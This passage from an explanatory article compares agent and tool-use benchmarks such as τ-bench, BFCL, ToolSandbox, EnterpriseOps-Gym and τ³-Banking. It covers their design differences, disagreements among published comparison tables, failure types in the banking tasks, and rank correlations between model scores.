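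| AppWorld | Yes | Not tested separately | None after the request | Yes | Final state, including unwanted changes |
| AppWorld-UL | Yes | Not tested separately | Simulated, with a fixed list of answers | Yes | Final state and whether the agent asked the necessary questions |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Yes | Yes, often in long chains | None after the request | Yes | Final database |

A test can have some of these features without the others. For example, API-Bank and EnterpriseOps-Gym both have stateful tools, but API-Bank mostly replays a script, while EnterpriseOps-Gym runs live but has no user to answer questions.

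AppWorld and AppWorld-UL differ mainly in whether there is a user, so comparing results on them gives some evidence of how having a user affects performance. BFCL 1–2 and τ-bench differ in every column, so if a model does well on the first and badly on the second, the two scores alone aren't enough to identify which difference caused the drop.

The amounts of conversation and tool use also vary separately. Lu and colleagues count about twice as many turns in a τ-bench test case as in a ToolSandbox one (29.3 against 13.9), but only slightly more tool calls (4.5 against 3.8). BFCL averages less than one call per case (0.78) because some cases require the model to make none. Tasks in τ³-Banking and EnterpriseOps-Gym both need about nine calls on average, although only τ³-Banking has a user to talk to.

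### Why published tables disagree

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones. Four of these tables and the text around them describe the same benchmarks in conflicting ways.

| Test | Lu and colleagues (ToolSandbox) | Yang and colleagues (RUT-Bench) | Banerjee and colleagues (CRM-Agent-Bench) | Malay and colleagues (EnterpriseOps-Gym) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
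| τ-bench | Not interactive; actions must match one sequence | Checks task completion, not tool calls | Does not enforce the order of steps | Has a simulated user and tests refusal |
| BFCL | Stateless | Versions 3–4 have a sandbox environment | Limited support for changing state | Not listed |
| API-Bank | Has tools that change state | Has a sandbox environment | Not listed | Stateless, with no database tables |

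The papers conflict most sharply over how τ-bench grades agents. Its grader compares final databases, so an agent can take a different route or retry a failed call without losing credit. Lu and colleagues write instead that the agent's actions must match a single predetermined sequence, which leaves no room to correct errors. The misreading is understandable, because τ-bench's answer keys list actions and Yao and colleagues call the database check *r*<sub>action</sub>. Lu and colleagues kept the description in their April 2025 version.

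Part of the criticism still applies, because an agent in τ-bench can't correct all of its errors. For example, it couldn't undo the early exchange of Yusuf Rossi's keyboard. However, ToolSandbox is sometimes stricter than τ-bench about the steps an agent takes, since its milestones can require a particular lookup.

Lu and colleagues call a test "interactive" if it lets the agent respond to errors and surprises and can grade whatever route the agent takes, whether or not it includes a conversation with a user. They therefore count ToolBench as interactive, even though no user ever replies to the agent. They don't count τ-bench, in which a simulated customer replies throughout.

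The descriptions of BFCL differ mainly because they refer to different versions. Lu and colleagues list 2,000 test cases with an average of two turns, which fits the early single-turn benchmark. "Stateless" was a fair description of that version but was out of date by the time their paper came out in April 2025. BFCL's developers had been revising the checker for version 3, which includes stateful conversations, since at least October 2024. Banerjee and colleagues cite the later paper by Patil and colleagues, which covers both stateless and stateful tasks, so their label "limited" is a compromise between the two. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by naming versions 3 and 4.

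API-Bank's tools write to databases, so Malay and colleagues are wrong to describe it as stateless, though they may have counted only linked tables like their own as state. Papers also disagree on the number of tools in τ-bench. Malay and colleagues count 28, which matches 15 for retail plus 13 for airline, while Lu and colleagues count 24, probably because they count tools shared by the two domains only once.

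Even where the tables agree, they can leave out an important difference. Yang and colleagues give BFCL and τ-bench the same mark for simulating an "ideal" user, although BFCL's user messages are fixed and τ-bench's customer reacts to the agent. Their own RUT-Bench has ticks for ideal, non-ideal and realistic users, but its messages are also fixed. Banerjee and colleagues' "on-policy user" column is more useful here because it separates BFCL from τ²-bench and ToolSandbox.

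Authors also choose columns that suit their own work. ToolSandbox has a tick in all four columns of its table, RUT-Bench in all nine of its own, and EnterpriseOps-Gym in all three of its yes-or-no columns. Such a table shows what is new about a benchmark but is a poor guide to what the others do well. For example, EnterpriseOps-Gym's table has no column for whether a user replies, the main feature that τ-bench has and EnterpriseOps-Gym lacks.

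### A bank with tools hidden in its documents

A bank customer has lost a wallet and asks support to freeze a card. The rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. The agent has to search the bank's internal documents to learn this while the customer waits.

The task comes from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), in which Shi, Zytek and colleagues extend τ-bench with a banking domain called τ-Banking, now usually known as τ³-Banking. The domain has 97 tasks and 698 documents, which total about 195,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The documents describe accounts, cards and internal procedures, such as when an agent may close an account. A task requires about 19 documents on average.

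The agent starts with 14 tools. The names and arguments of another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent can call these through a general tool once it has found them. An agent that never finds the right document can't make the right change, and the grader detects this by comparing the database with the expected final state.

To build the documents, Shi and colleagues had language models produce a structured list of products, with details such as fees and interest rates, and then used other prompts to turn parts of the list into articles. With the list, a program can check that a customer's conditions lead to only one product. For example, only one savings account should have an interest rate below 3%, early direct deposit and no overdraft fees.

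The simulated customer follows rules that depend on what the agent does. In one case, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer says that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. The rest of the conversation is unscripted. Annotators read 194 conversations and found only four in which the customer made an error that could prevent success.

Shi and colleagues tried several ways to search the documents, including keyword search, search by similarity of meaning, and a command line for exploring the files. The best result in March 2026 was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2 with the command line. No combination of model and search method solved more than 13.4% of the tasks on all four attempts.

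Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues put exactly the necessary documents into the prompt, the best score rose to 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5. That model's failure rate fell from about 75% with the command line to about 60%, so removing the need to search eliminated only a fifth of its failures. Putting all 698 documents into the prompt worked much worse than searching, with a top score of about 12%. Without any documents, models averaged about 2%, nearly all of which could come from two tasks that test whether the agent reports that the information isn't there.

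A language model helped sort the failures. The largest group, about 23%, involved inefficient searches or unfounded assumptions. When one customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. In another 14.5%, agents misjudged how products affect each other. For example, they recommended a savings account with a bonus for cardholders, although another account paid more interest without any bonus.

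About 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. One customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents simply followed the order in which the customer had asked. In about 4%, agents trusted the customer too much. A customer claimed that the bank had approved several disputes, and agents paid out the credits without checking, although the system had just told them that a dispute was still under review. (These groups cover less than half of the failures, so they aren't a full account of what goes wrong.)

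By 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Their order means little, since the 0.8 points between first and third are less than one task out of 97. The best score had doubled in about nine months and passed what Claude Opus 4.5 achieved when given the right documents, though some of the rise may come from corrections to the tasks and differences in the test set-up. The top models still fail about half of the runs, so the benchmark can measure further progress, while telecom no longer can.

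### Do the benchmarks rank models alike?

Two benchmarks that measure much the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order. Shi et al. and Malay et al. tested five of the same models in early 2026, which allows a small comparison.

| Model | τ-Banking, command-line search | τ-Banking, documents supplied | EnterpriseOps-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 37.4% |
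| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 25.5% | 32.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 28.0% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For *n* models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*<sub>i</sub>² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

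where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, is second on EnterpriseOps-Gym and fourth on τ-Banking with search, so its *d* is 2 and it adds 4 to the sum. Over all five models the sum is 10, which gives ρ = 0.5. With the documents supplied, ρ is 0.7.

These figures suggest moderate agreement, but five models are too few to establish it. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 27 would match EnterpriseOps-Gym's order at least as closely as τ-Banking's order with search does. The result is also sensitive to small score differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are only 0.1 points apart on EnterpriseOps-Gym, and if they swapped places, ρ would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

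Even repeating the same test doesn't reproduce its ranking perfectly. Banerjee and colleagues ran 16 systems on CRM-Agent-Bench three times and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between rounds. Two different benchmarks are unlikely to agree more closely than that when the leading models' scores are so close together.

A change within one benchmark can reorder models too. GPT-5.2 ranks first of the five models on τ-Banking when it has to search for documents and last when it is given them. One likely reason is that it searches more. With the tools that look up documents by query, it averaged 18.5 searches per task, against 8.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. Searching more helps only when the model has to find the documents itself, and it can take more time. With the command line, GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long per task as Claude Opus 4.5 for almost the same score.

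GPT-5.2 leads on τ-Banking but ranks poorly on BFCL 4, where the user is scripted and it trails GLM-4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and o3. The main results of the two papers from early 2026 don't include those three models, so the benchmarks' rankings can't be correlated.

More recent leaderboards also have different models at the top. None of the top three models on τ³-Banking is among the top three on EnterpriseOps-Gym, which Artificial Analysis lists as Claude Fable 5 and two Gemini Flash models. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks rank models differently, because the top three on each list are within about one point of each other, and a model just outside one top three may be almost as good.

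Rankings also change with the subject of the tasks, even when the design stays the same. EnterpriseOps-Gym tests Teams workspace management and customer service with the same agent program, the same kind of grader and no simulated user. In Malay and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model on Teams, solving 51.0% of the tasks, while GPT-5 solved 26.3%. In customer service, GPT-5 was the best with 36.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16.7%. Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in July, when GPT-5.5 ranked first of 28 models in customer service but 20th on Teams.

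Benchmarks that cover the same kind of work can also rank models differently. τ-Banking is also about customer service, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within about three points of the leader on it. For the five models in the table, τ-Banking with search has a rank correlation of only 0.2 with EnterpriseOps-Gym's customer-service tasks, lower than its correlation with EnterpriseOps-Gym as a whole. A developer who chooses a model by its overall rank on either benchmark could therefore pick one that does poorly at a particular job.

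### Matching the test to the question

A benchmark's design determines what a developer can learn about an agent from the score, so developers should decide what they want to know before choosing a benchmark.

| Question about the agent | Design that can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it choose the right function and arguments? | Single calls with an answer key | BFCL 1–2 |
| Does it notice and repair its own mistakes? | A live run with stateful tools | BFCL 3–4, ToolSandbox |
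| Can it work out what has to happen first? | State dependencies | ToolSandbox, EnterpriseOps-Gym |
| Does it ask for missing information? | A user who has the information, and a grader that records the questions | AppWorld-UL |
| Can it apply written rules in a conversation? | A policy document and a simulated customer | τ-bench with corrected tasks |
| Can it find the rules and tools it needs? | A large collection of documents to search | τ³-Banking |
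| Can it get another person to carry out a repair? | A user with tools | τ²-bench telecom |
| Does it leave unrelated data alone? | A check for unwanted changes | AppWorld, EnterpriseOps-Gym |
| Does it follow a required procedure? | Checks on the steps as well as the result | CRM-Agent-Bench |

A developer can add repeated runs to any of the live designs to find out whether the agent succeeds every time.

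Petra Lind's shop would need several of these tests. τ-bench's retail tasks are the closest match to its work, but the shop would have to add a check that the agent waits for confirmation before it cancels an order. The shop could use a BFCL 1–2 score to rule out a model that can't form a proper call, but the score would be little help in judging which of two strong models handles customers better.

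The most useful way to find out why an agent fails is to run the same tasks with one difficulty removed. Barres and colleagues removed the user, Chen and colleagues removed the need to ask questions, and Shi and colleagues removed the need to search. The shop could do the same on its own tasks. If its agent keeps promising Petra $55, the developer can put the rule about the delivery fee in the prompt. If the agent then promises $50, it had trouble finding the rule, but if it still promises $55, it has trouble applying it.
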